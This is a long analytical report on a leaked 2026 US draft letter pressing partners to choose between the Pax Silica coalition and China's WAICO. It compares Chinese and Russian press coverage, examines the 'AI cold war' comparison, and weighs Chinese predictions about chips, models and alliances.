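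Phoenix wrote for readers of Chinese, which suggests that the audience mattered. The best evidence is that Global Times predicted the plan's failure more confidently in its English report than in its Chinese one, although the owner and the news were the same. Readership and state interest are hard to separate, because Beijing had a reason to tell foreign governments that they could safely ignore Washington. China Daily is the exception, because it also writes for foreigners but warned of damage.

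Readers' practical concerns may have shaped coverage in the Russian business press. A split in the technology world is a problem for these readers whether or not the American letter succeeds. CNews has a permanent section on replacing imported technology, and the experts it cites warned about supply chains, standards and access to advanced products, all of which affect what its readers can buy. On the day Vedomosti published its article, its technology section reported that servers had become more expensive in Russia.

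The articles share so many facts because they rely on Reuters, and this may also explain a few of their differences. In an early version of Martina's story, the Chinese embassy had not yet responded. AsiaOne was still running that version about six hours after Vesti.ru's report, so the Russian journalists who worked overnight probably had no Chinese reply to quote. Aleshin may have added Gao Zhikai's old remark instead. By the evening of 16 August, China Daily could quote the embassy's reply.

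The most likely explanation is a combination in which Reuters supplied the facts, genre determined whether an article offered a remedy, and Beijing's interest in foreign readers made Global Times more confident than the evidence allowed. But a handful of articles is not enough to choose between these explanations, because the factors they rely on almost always occur together in this sample. The three Chinese pieces in the table are in English, come from Party newspapers and are mostly opinion, while the four Russian ones are in Russian and mostly news.

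English coverage of the letter by the Russian outlets RT and Sputnik would be a better test because, like Global Times, they are state media that write for foreigners. If they also predicted failure, that would suggest state media tend to do so when writing for foreigners. If they treated the split as real, China's particular stake in WAICO would be the better explanation.

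## Where does the phrase "AI cold war" come from, and does the comparison fit?

The phrase "AI cold war" was almost eight years old when the draft letter leaked. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, traces it to an article that Nicholas Thompson and Ian Bremmer wrote for the American technology magazine Wired in October 2018. In August 2026, Bremmer doubted that Washington should tie Pax Silica to a choice between the US and China.

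### From Wired to The Next Web

*AI, AI, Oh…*, a NextDraft newsletter item about the Wired article, quotes the article's description of two powers "rapidly retreating into positions of competitive isolation". According to He and Heeks, Thompson and Bremmer traced the comparison to an essay on the dangers of AI by Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and wrote that such talk was widespread in the American media by midsummer 2018.

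Some specialists disagreed even then. *The Algorithms of August*, which the Washington think tank CNAS posted in September 2018, compares AI with electricity rather than a weapon. On that view, many countries would compete over AI, and the US-Chinese face-off the media expected was unlikely.

Thompson and Bremmer meant the phrase as a warning. In their closing paragraphs, quoted by the blogger pbokelly (2018), they recommend that the US "wrap Beijing in a technology embrace" and write AI rules with China, but this advice caught on less than the phrase did.

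Cold War imagery returned in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones. Liu and Widder (2026) write in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* that within days of the release, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer told his colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957.

On 10 November 2025, the Wall Street Journal published *The AI Cold War That Will Redefine Everything*, by Josh Chin and Raffaele Huang. The headline presents the cold war as a fact, but Chin and Huang wrote more cautiously that the race was "drawing comparisons with the Cold War", in a sentence quoted in the Atlantic Council's *It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence*. The long extracts in Slashdot's *Fear Drives the AI 'Cold War' Between America and China* are mostly about fear. Washington worried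 that "authoritarian AI" would erode US technological supremacy, and Beijing worried that falling behind would let the US cut short China's rise.

By the summer of 2026, headline writers were already using the phrase. *Are the US and China entering an AI Cold War?* (Combs, 2026) appeared on 21 July, five days after the founding of WAICO. The Next Web then applied the phrase to the letter. The headline of its first report, by Stanciuc on 15 August, was about picking "a side on AI". A second headline, on the morning of 17 August, was about America's allies picking a side "in the AI cold war". Reuters had reported nothing new about the letter between the two headlines.

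The Next Web's second article uses "AI cold war" only in the headline and the last paragraph. Its historical parallel is the campaign against Huawei, and it never mentions the Soviet Union. Vedomosti used the phrase "cold world war" two days later.

### A curtain or a war

Neither of the main Chinese pieces on the letter uses the words "cold war", but both use related terms. The Global Times commentary refers to a "political iron curtain", and the China Daily editorial ends with a warning against "bloc confrontation".

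Chinese writers do not avoid the term altogether. Global Times complained of a "technological Cold War mentality" in July, and Phoenix blamed "Cold War thinking" in August. Both were describing American attitudes. He and Heeks found the same pattern in official statements, in which Beijing condemns the "cold war mentality" behind American restrictions but rejects talk of a "new cold war" as a smear by "some political forces in the US".

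The distinction matters because a war has two sides. If there is an AI cold war, China is fighting it too, and readers may count its mineral restrictions and its recruitment for WAICO as moves in the contest. If one side has instead drawn a curtain, everyone else is only shut out, the remedy is to pull it back, and a third country has no reason to ask what China has been doing.

"Bloc confrontation" is less one-sided because it implies two blocs. China Daily still makes it one-sided by mentioning "exclusionary alliances" in the same sentence and attributing them only to Washington. Qi and Yin came closest to the Russian picture when they cited experts on "a bipolar AI world divided into two rival blocs", but they presented Washington as the cause.

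The phrase "iron curtain" has an awkward history for a Chinese party newspaper. Winston Churchill made it famous in 1946 as an accusation against Moscow, and the communist governments of Eastern Europe fortified their borders largely to keep their own citizens in. Global Times turned the accusation against the United States. It probably also helped that the phrase does not liken China to the Soviet Union, which lost the Cold War.

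### He and Heeks's study

Yujia He and Richard Heeks published their study in St Antony's International Review, an Oxford journal. They searched Google Scholar and Web of Science for "AI cold war", discarded works that were unrelated to international relations or about other pairs of powers, and kept 62 publications from 2024 or earlier. They also added policy documents from government agencies, congressional commissions and think tanks. They did not select these documents systematically, because far too many use the phrase.

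He and Heeks separate "AI race" and "AI competition" from "AI arms race" and "AI cold war". The second pair presents the other country as a threat so serious that it justifies exceptional measures, which scholars call securitisation. "Cold war" also adds military imagery and prompts readers to look for parallels with the original Cold War.

Writers who accept the narrative argue mainly that most AI technology has both civilian and military uses, that it is harder to confine to one territory than a missile, and that nobody knows all its future applications. They also point out that the Pentagon's 2023 strategy for adopting AI aims at "decisive superiority on the battlefield" and that the Chinese military is preparing for what it calls "intelligentized warfare". Some add that AI will help decide whether democracies or autocracies shape the world order.

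The critics' first objection is that the narrative exaggerates China's abilities. One publication in the review counted 61 notable machine learning models from the US and 15 from China, and a 2024 index of governments' readiness for AI ranked China 23rd. These figures are out of date. As He and Heeks note, DeepSeek matched some leading American models early in 2025.

The critics also cite the "bomber gap" and the "missile gap", supposed Soviet leads that turned out not to exist. These examples are a good warning about threat estimates but an odd argument against the comparison, because overestimating the rival was common during the Cold War.

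A second objection is that the comparison benefits people who make it. American technology companies can use it to tell Congress that regulation would hand victory to China, and defence contractors can use it to ask for money. He and Heeks cite critics who say that Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who chaired a national commission on AI, warned of the Chinese threat while pursuing investments in Chinese AI. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites' Impunity* (2026) repeated the charge about regulation nine days after the letter leaked. The charge may well be true, but the warnings about China could still be accurate.

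The remaining objections are about harm. The rhetoric makes joint research harder and draws on older anti-Asian prejudice, and critics accuse the FBI of having racially profiled Chinese-American scientists. The rhetoric may also undermine cooperation on safety. It also implies that third countries will have to choose sides. Thompson and Bremmer predicted in 2018 that this would seem "uncomfortably close to the arms and security pacts that defined the Cold War", and many people saw the draft letter in much that way.

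He and Heeks add that two camps are too few, since the EU is level with China in the number of patents that companies hold. But patents are a weak measure of who can train the most capable models, and the two-power picture is more accurate when judged by that ability. Their more useful criticism is that hardly anyone had studied how poorer countries see the narrative.

Because the review relied on a search for the exact phrase, it covers people who like or dislike the phrase but misses those who study the same rivalry without using the term. The review also ends before Pax Silica and WAICO existed, so it cannot settle whether the comparison fits the events of 2026.

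### Against the US-Soviet contest

In a loose sense, a cold war is any hostile rivalry between powers that stop short of fighting each other. The heading "A Cold War But Not the Cold War", on Vision of Humanity, a website run by a peace research institute, uses the term this way. The US and China easily meet that definition, but so have many other pairs of countries. The phrase is powerful because it recalls the US-Soviet contest of 1947 to 1991, and the comparison with that contest fits better in some respects than in others.

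Rival groupings exist, but unlike NATO and the Warsaw Pact, they don't require members to defend one another. Members of Pax Silica promise to "seek" and "endeavour", and members of WAICO promise to cooperate on governance.

Exclusive membership has a fairly close Cold War precedent. In July 1947, Czechoslovakia accepted an invitation to the Paris conference on the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe. Stalin told its ministers that he would regard attendance as a hostile act, and the government withdrew within days. Kazakhstan faced similar pressure in August 2026, this time from Washington, but it risked only its place in a non-binding coalition, a far milder penalty than Czechoslovakia risked. The Cold War blocs also allowed some double membership outside the military alliances. Romania, for example, joined the International Monetary Fund in 1972 while it belonged to the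 Warsaw Pact.

The comparison is weakest on trade. The US and China traded about $582 billion in goods in 2024, roughly thirty times as much after inflation as the $4.5 billion or so that the US and the Soviet Union traded in 1979. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the two governments have proposed tariff cuts on some $30 billion of imports. That is more than all US-Soviet trade in 1979 in today's money. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the US did not want to separate the two economies: "We just need to de-risk."

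The comparison fits export controls much better. The closest parallel is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which Western governments set up in 1949 and ran from Paris until 1994. Its members were most of NATO, Japan and, in its later years, Australia. They kept common lists of military, nuclear and industrial goods that none of them would sell to communist countries, including China, unless all the other members agreed to an exception.

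CoCom was an informal committee with no treaty behind it, but it restricted trade for more than forty years, with each government enforcing its lists through national law. Pax Silica could therefore matter even though critics dismiss it as non-binding. But CoCom had agreed lists, and Pax Silica has barely begun. In November 2026, ten of its participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the ten signatories, which do not include the Netherlands, home of ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines.

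Washington also has its own export controls, which deliberately allow some sales. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, which he called the company's second-tier AI chip, was the best that China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies were ordering few of them. CoCom also allowed exceptions, so licensed sales do not undermine the Cold War comparison.

CoCom's members restricted the sale of goods, whereas the letter would restrict membership of an organisation. The letter's threat is closer to the Battle Act, a 1951 American law that let Washington cut off aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc. Presidents made exceptions for allies, and Kazakhstan might hope for a similar exception because of its uranium.

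Ideology plays a smaller part than it did in the Cold War. Under Secretary Helberg told the Hudson Institute that the AI race was "a fundamental struggle for the architecture of the 21st century", and the Pax Silica Declaration, as printed by NE Global, refers to securing "the foundations of free enterprise". But countries have not divided by political system, since Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration and Brazil helped to found WAICO. That alone is weak evidence of a difference, because Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped to found NATO. The bigger difference is that Moscow expected its allies in Eastern Europe to adopt one-party rule and a planned economy, while Beijing offers models and training courses and asks for neither.

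Some countries refuse to choose a side now, as some did during the Cold War, but they do it differently. The Non-Aligned Movement of 1961 brought together governments that stayed out of both military blocs, whereas Kazakhstan joined both AI groupings. Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026) cites the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, which found that many middle powers are not choosing sides over AI regulation but "joining everything". The newspaper uses this finding against the San Francisco Declaration, but it is weak support for that argument. A government can easily sit in several forums on regulation, but it is harder to promise each of two rivals that it will keep their sensitive technology safe from the other.

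### The best case for the comparison, and a rival one

The comparison fits best when it concerns who can build the most capable AI systems. In *The New Bipolar World of AI*, Tugendhat defines AI sovereignty as the ability to design, train, run and secure such systems independently, and argues that this ability is concentrating in the US and China. On this view, it hardly matters that the charters are vague or that Kazakhstan signed two of them.

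Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026) adds evidence that each government was trying to keep its best technology from the other. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department briefly barred foreign nationals from using the most advanced models made by the American company Anthropic. A month later, Reuters reported that Beijing was considering limits of its own.

The same article questions whether "sovereign" AI in Europe or the Gulf states will break up the duopoly, as some expect. Britain, France and several other countries built their own nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and the world stayed bipolar. A national language model may likewise protect a country without making it a third pole.

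Al Majalla also cites an argument against the comparison from the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle, who says that competition in AI need not be zero-sum and that middle powers can avoid joining a camp. It adds that Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before 1914 in a world with several great powers, so a race between two countries does not prove that the world is split into two camps.

Private companies are another problem for the comparison. Segal observes in *The AI Balance of Power* that private laboratories hold most of the knowledge of how to build advanced models and increasingly rival states in power. Soviet missile bureaus, by contrast, had no shareholders or foreign customers. Caixin Global also points out that software crosses borders much more easily than hardware, which limits how completely rival blocs can be separated.

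Opponents of the comparison might also cite the US-China summits of autumn 2026, but the Cold War superpowers reached similar agreements. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that in September, Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents and on faster work on military crisis communications. In November, by Bessent's account, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and later signed arms control treaties.

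Niall Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt proposed a different comparison in Foreign Affairs on 20 October. The Chinese translation, Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), describes two "AI empires" that can make other countries dependent even without building alliances or coercing anyone. The American empire is short of electricity and the Chinese one is short of advanced chips, and each may exhaust itself paying for the race.

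The two comparisons have different implications for the draft letter. The declaration a country signs matters if this is a cold war, but if the empire comparison is right, what matters is whose chips, cloud services and models the country runs on. A government could then leave WAICO and depend on China as much as before. The empire comparison better fits what is known about Pax Silica and WAICO, because neither requires much of its members. The Chinese translators warned readers that calling China an "empire" reflects Western bias.

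### Can the phrase harden the division?

He and Heeks report a worry that talk of a cold war becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy. Paul Triolo, a former US government analyst, also called the arms race a self-fulfilling prophecy in the Wall Street Journal, because neither side could trust the other to observe limits on advanced AI. His argument is about distrust, which does not depend on what the rivalry is called. The phrase itself would do harm only if it affected someone's decisions.

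The phrase could have an effect in domestic politics, for example. A senator who hears "Sputnik moment" thinks of the spending that followed Sputnik, and a company that opposes a safety law can argue that the country is at war. Beijing's constant complaints about a "cold war mentality" have probably also helped to make the phrase popular, according to He and Heeks.

Even so, they report no study that measures whether the phrase changed a policy. American chip controls and Chinese mineral restrictions would exist whatever the rivalry was called. The autumn's agreements came after a summer of cold war headlines, so the headlines did not prevent them. The two governments do seem to care about wording. According to the White House, Trump and Xi agreed in September to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence.

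The phrase is more likely to influence governments that have not chosen a side. The Next Web ended its article by telling America's partners that the "comfortable era of hedging your bets is drawing to a close". An official who believes this may choose a side before receiving any letter. But some countries avoided choosing a side during the Cold War. Yugoslavia broke with Stalin in 1948, took American aid, helped to found the Non-Aligned Movement and in 1964 became an associate of Comecon, the Soviet-led economic organisation.

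## Has the American push failed, as Chinese media predicted?

By early December 2026, there was no solid evidence that the State Department had sent its letter, so it is hard to judge Chinese newspapers' predictions about how governments would respond to it. The newspapers also made claims about chips, models and American influence, which are easier to check.

Their forecasts contain three separate predictions, and any of them could be right while the others are wrong.

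| Prediction | Where it appeared | What would support it | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countries will refuse to choose | Global Times report and commentary | Governments that receive the letter stay in both groupings, or join WAICO afterwards | Kazakhstan leaves one grouping, or other governments turn down WAICO because of the rule |
| Pressure will speed up Chinese alternatives | Global Times commentary | Chinese chips and models advance or spread faster because of American restrictions | Chinese companies still depend on American chips, or foreign users choose Chinese models for unrelated reasons |
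| The US will isolate itself | Global Times commentary, China Daily editorial | Members leave Pax Silica or stay out of its new projects | Membership grows, or members accept further commitments |

The predictions also cover different lengths of time. A government can answer a letter within weeks, but a country needs years to build a chip industry, and an alliance can take even longer to decay.

### What became of the letter

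The Next Web reported on 19 August that the letter was still unsent. According to Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026), Washington was still preparing it in early September. On 9 November, Allen Alekeyev wrote in an Astana Times column, *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (2026), that Washington had not sent the letter and might still change the wording. But Reuters had written much the same in August, and Alekeyev may have repeated it without checking whether it was still true.

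Caixin Global published a summary, labelled as AI-generated, of a commentary by the economist Alicia García-Herrero. According to the summary, Singapore received a letter in August telling it to choose sides. That conflicts with the other reports, and summarising software could easily turn a drafted letter into a delivered one. A human editor probably made the same mistake in the early version of Xinhua's Chinese dispatch.

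If Washington did shelve the letter, it may have done so because officials expected partners to refuse, in which case Global Times was partly right. But officials may also have wanted to avoid a quarrel with Beijing before the autumn summits, or the draft may never have had senior support. No official has given a reason, so shelving the letter wouldn't by itself show that Global Times was right.

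### Kazakhstan kept both memberships

Kazakhstan, the obvious test case, did not leave either grouping. Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) reported on 26 August that Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan were pushing back. Its photograph shows the heads of the Chinese and Kazakh academies of sciences in Beijing on 18 August, after they agreed to expand cooperation on AI. That was four days after the leak, and national academies rarely negotiate so quickly, so the agreement was probably not a response to the letter. The headline was premature, since Washington had barely begun to apply pressure.

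Alekeyev wrote that Astana had made no public comment on the letter and was offering Beijing its presence in China's new institution and Washington its support for American-preferred norms. Those norms included the "Washington Model", a set of voluntary AI safety rules that six American companies signed at the White House in September. Kazakhstan also developed its language model AlemLLM in partnership with the Chinese company 01.AI, and its teachers had access to generative AI through OpenAI licences.

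Beijing made a point of welcoming Kazakhstan. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan first among the five founders it names besides China. In *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, published in October by RUSI, a London defence think tank, Assel Bitabar writes that President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev stood at Xi Jinping's right for the group photograph in Shanghai. Tokayev also spoke second at the conference, ahead of the UN Secretary-General, and began in Mandarin.

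In hardware, however, Kazakhstan leans heavily towards the United States. According to RUSI, both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200 chips, and the first started late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence. The government plans a "Data Center Valley" at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining city, with the American developer Firebird. The minister responsible says it will have 100,000 graphics processors and cost $10 billion. On 2 October, seven weeks after the leak, Kazakh telecoms companies and Firebird's local arm signed an initial agreement to build a data centre.

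Washington could therefore hurt Kazakhstan badly by refusing export licences, without expelling it from Pax Silica. Kazakhstan could not safely refuse the American plan. It had kept both memberships without visible penalty because Washington had not used its strongest means of pressure.

Kazakhstan also has some leverage. Analysts told RFE/RL (2026), the US-funded broadcaster, that Astana knows it can offer rare earth metals to both the West and the East. But an undeveloped mineral deposit is worth less in a negotiation than a chip shipment due next year.

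### What other addressees did

Three other governments show how little the known reactions reveal about the letter.

Singapore had the most to lose from having to choose sides. It was a founder of Pax Silica, and in September it was still considering an invitation to WAICO, the Chinese body. On 15 November it signed the San Francisco Declaration, the Pax Silica agreement on protecting sensitive technology, which it could do without rejecting WAICO. Singapore is cautious about such invitations anyway, so its hesitation over WAICO may not have been due to the leaked letter, though a supporter of the letter could argue that it was.

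Lithuania moved towards Washington. Kauno diena's *Lietuva prisijungė prie JAV iniciatyvos stiprinti bendradarbiavimą dirbtinio intelekto srityje* reported that it signed the AI Opportunity Statement in June, which made it one of the letter's 35 addressees. In September its foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, told a White House official in Washington that Lithuania planned to join Pax Silica, according to Daily Baltic's *Budrys* (2026). Lithuania already had reason to prefer Washington before the letter, because it had been at odds with Beijing since 2021, when it allowed Taiwan to open a representative office in Vilnius.

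Italy joined Pax Silica in July but did not join WAICO. Il Foglio's *Trump wants to impose a binary choice on AI* reported that Mario Nobile, the head of Italy's digital agency, attended the AI conference in Shanghai that same month and afterwards said he "fully" agreed with Xi's position that AI must serve the common good. Nobile's remark would not break any rule in the letter, and a government can keep up this kind of friendly contact indefinitely while belonging to only one grouping. If most of the letter's addressees do the same, Washington could get full compliance and still change very little.

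### How the two memberships changed

In August, The Next Web compared WAICO's 38 members with Pax Silica's 25 signatories, under a headline about China's alliance growing "just as Washington tells countries to choose". The timing is less striking given the order in which countries signed.

| Period | Pax Silica | WAICO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | 7 founders | Did not exist |
| June 2026 | 24 | Did not exist |
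| July 2026 | 25, after Italy joined | 29 at the founding on 16 July, at least 36 by the end of the month |
| August 2026 | 25 | 38 |
| October and November 2026 | 25 | 38 "founding members" |

At least seven of WAICO's nine new members signed on 31 July, two weeks before the letter leaked, so the leak could have prompted at most two of them to join.

Both autumn figures are weak. The Pax Silica figure comes from RUSI in late October, but Bitabar links to the State Department's July announcement about Italy, so the count would miss anyone who joined afterwards. The WAICO figure of 38 founding members comes from Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, as quoted in *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), a blogger's account of a ministry briefing. "Founding member" may be a closed category, so later members might not count.

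If the figures are right, neither Pax Silica nor WAICO grew between August and the autumn. That makes it harder to credit the letter with keeping Pax Silica members out of WAICO, because countries with no reason to fear Washington were not joining it either.

Guo also said at the briefing that China's legislature had just ratified WAICO's founding agreement. Guo described China as taking the lead in ratifying it, which suggests that most other signatories had not yet done so. China still had to get the organisation physically running. The draft letter's rule depends on conflicting expectations, and in November WAICO was hardly able to set any.

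### How far Chinese models have spread

The second prediction is that American pressure will speed up the growth of Chinese alternatives. For models, the growth is easy to show. *The U.S. government wants allies to pick a side* (Lazarus, 2026) reported figures from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Qwen had three billion downloads, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. Developers had also made more than 300,000 modified versions of Qwen.

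Hugging Face counts requests for files, not users, so a system that fetches the same model every time it starts adds to the total each time. Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models, which also raises its total. The comparison leaves out the strongest American models, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run those on their own servers and nobody can download them. The download numbers are good evidence that developers prefer Qwen among open models, but they don't show that the world uses more Chinese AI than American AI.

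Better evidence comes from the Republican chairs of two US House committees, who have no wish to flatter Beijing. On 20 November they published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs call the trend a security risk, warn that removing the models later would take years, and want to bar them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

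So Chinese models have spread even in the United States. But the chairmen's report attributes this to the models being cheap, easy to customise and good, rather than to American pressure. The Hugging Face figures cover a period that ended before the leak, so the letter cannot have contributed to them.

Other American decisions may have contributed. In June, after Washington put export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, told a panel that more governments were calling for AI sovereignty. He expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*. The Global Times commentary described the same mechanism. Khan's phrase is also a sensible estimate of the effect's size, since American pressure adds only a little to a preference that comes mostly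 from price.

### The hardware gap

By contrast, American pressure is a very plausible cause of China's effort to make its own chips, since Chinese companies would otherwise have kept buying Nvidia's. But the results of that effort are much less impressive.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the world's largest. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia does, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. Comparing two sites doesn't show the overall gap between the countries, since China could in principle make up for small sites by having many of them, though it would need enough chips to fill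 them.

There was also progress in December, when the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). This commercial use is a point in favour of Global Times, but it is limited to inference, which means running a finished model for users. Training a new frontier model is harder for a chip supplier, because thousands of chips have to work together on one calculation for weeks.

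For the harder job, Chinese laboratories have relied partly on renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, which they did not have to import. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who said that Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost such access entirely.

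Moonshot's estimate fits poorly with the Chinese commentary. By late 2026, after four years of American chip controls, one of China's best laboratories still expected to slow down by half without American hardware. The controls may yet produce a strong Chinese chip industry, but the one they have produced so far, though useful, is too small.

The November rule should not be confused with the letter, since it would have the same effect if Pax Silica did not exist.

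### García-Herrero's argument

García-Herrero's commentary in Caixin Global examines this contrast between models and chips. She argues that governments have divided telephones and the internet at the surface, with censorship, China's Great Firewall and rules on where companies may store data, but never at the base, because a network becomes more valuable as it reaches more people. AI need not follow that pattern, in her view, because a few countries control its hardware and inspectors can stop physical goods at a border.

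Models cannot split in the same way. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and a government that wanted to ban one would have to police every developer in the country. Closed models' capabilities also spread, because rivals can train a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. This method, called distillation, leaves almost no trace.

Her conclusion is gloomier than the one in Global Times. Two chip industries, two sets of standards and duplicated data centres would cost everyone money, while the leaks in the software layer would keep both governments from getting the security they wanted. She blames Washington for turning a supply-chain coalition into a loyalty test and Beijing for using WAICO in its own bid to lead.

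The distinction is sound, but the layers depend on each other, since a model that anyone can download is of little use to a country without chips to run it. Washington's control of hardware therefore gives it some control over the use of Chinese models, at least at large scale. Beijing was also considering limits on foreign access to its models, which could make the software layer less open.

García-Herrero also thinks that Singapore cannot comply with the letter, because banning Chinese models would severely weaken its economy and would not work anyway. That would be a strong objection to a ban, but Singapore could decline WAICO's invitation and still use Chinese models such as Qwen.

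Europe, in her view, is in the same position with more at stake. It passed up an opportunity when it signed the Pax Silica Declaration in June, because neither power can replace ASML's lithography machines. She argues that the EU is giving that leverage to the US for almost nothing, and will lose it if China masters advanced lithography. This is the best argument in the Chinese press that an American ally might want to keep its distance. It supports bargaining harder inside the coalition or staying out of it, but gives no reason to favor WAICO.

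### Has the US isolated itself?

Global Times predicted that the American alliance would become a "self-enclosed island". If that were happening, some members would presumably be trying to leave, but there is no report of any country leaving Pax Silica after the leak.

The San Francisco Declaration is the best evidence that the American push has not failed. All seven founders of Pax Silica signed it, along with India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. According to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), they agreed to treat the protection of critical technology supply chains as a shared endeavour. The Emirati signature shows that a government can want more independence from Washington and still agree to cooperate more closely with it. In June, a senior Emirati official, Omran Sharaf, had told Axios that his country's goal was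 "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners".

Kazakhstan and the EU were not among the ten. Kazakhstan's absence is weak evidence that it was being punished, because the signing took place at what the State Department called a founders' retreat, and more than half of the coalition was missing.

The declaration also lacks detail. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), from a small American site that follows federal agencies, found no account of how the governments would carry out their promises. In March the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund, but the site could not establish from public records how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. Even the full amount would be a fortieth of what Kazakhstan's minister expects for Ekibastuz alone. Washington is not isolated,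 but it has been quicker to ask for commitments than to provide money.

European unease about Pax Silica predates the letter. In June, *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), a Global Times report, cited Euronews on French critics who called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe". The EU joined anyway, and the report also notes that the Netherlands, Germany and Greece announced their participation that week. This fits poorly with the newspaper's August picture of an island.

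The US could become more closed in one sense. If Congress follows the House chairmen, parts of the American economy will lose access to Chinese open-weight models that companies elsewhere may use freely. This loss would result from a domestic security policy and could happen even if no ally deserted the US.

### Was it reasonable to make countries choose?

Washington had a better case than the Chinese coverage allowed, even if that coverage correctly predicted resistance. According to New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*, Helberg told a congressional committee that the question was "who will control the industrial foundations that make AI possible", and who would have to depend on them. At the Hudson Institute in January, he said that opponents were weaponising supply chains and using dependency "as a leash", a claim that is hard to dismiss given China's mineral restrictions.

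The argument for exclusive membership starts with the sales to China that all members of a coalition give up when they coordinate export controls. If one member takes benefits from both the coalition and Beijing, it gains at the others' expense, and they will become less willing to give up those sales. A single leak can also undo everyone's restraint. Washington cannot easily see what a partner does with a chip or a trade secret, but it can see whether the partner has signed an agreement in Shanghai, so it can use the signature as a crude test of loyalty.

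There is also an argument that asking countries to choose early is kinder to them. Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department official who now works for a congressional commission on China, warned in Axios of a "Huawei model on steroids", in which poorer countries come to rely on Chinese infrastructure that does not work with American systems. A country that has already built its data centres around one supplier would find it very expensive to switch.

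However, WAICO membership is a poor sign of the danger, because a country can sign the agreement without installing any equipment or transferring any secrets. Kazakhstan is in WAICO and runs its supercomputers on Nvidia chips, while a government outside WAICO can fill its data centres with Huawei's. A rule about conduct would apply to the second country but not the first. Washington has used such rules successfully, for example when the Emirati company G42 removed its Huawei equipment. The San Francisco Declaration's concern with unauthorised technology transfers also supports this approach.

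Helberg seemed to agree in January, when he said he was not interested in a "purity test" for partners because with that standard "you would quickly run out of friends" (quoted in Fortune). The letter's defenders would have to explain what had changed since then, other than the founding of an organisation that had not yet started work.

Bremmer worried that Trump's policies may not last, which gives governments another reason not to commit. In GZERO Media, he also doubted that AI is a zero-sum technology and expected its risks to require more coordination among countries. Rival camps would make that coordination harder.

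A supporter of the letter could answer the point about Trump by citing interest in Congress, where a Senate committee wants the State Department to write a strategy that covers Pax Silica, according to Bureaucracy Times. But the committee's explanatory text is not law, and a foreign minister deciding on ten years of infrastructure would be right to want more. The letter's history also supports Bremmer's objection. A government that rushed to choose in August because of the leak would have given up its other options to satisfy a demand that Washington had apparently still not made three months later.

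### A verdict on each prediction

**The prediction that countries will refuse to choose has not been tested.** Kazakhstan belongs to both groupings, but that shows only that a country can do so while nobody enforces a rule against it. To test the prediction, Washington would have to send the letter and back it with a credible threat, most likely involving chip licences. Kazakhstan might well then leave WAICO, since it would lose little by doing so and $10 billion of planned investment depends on American chips.

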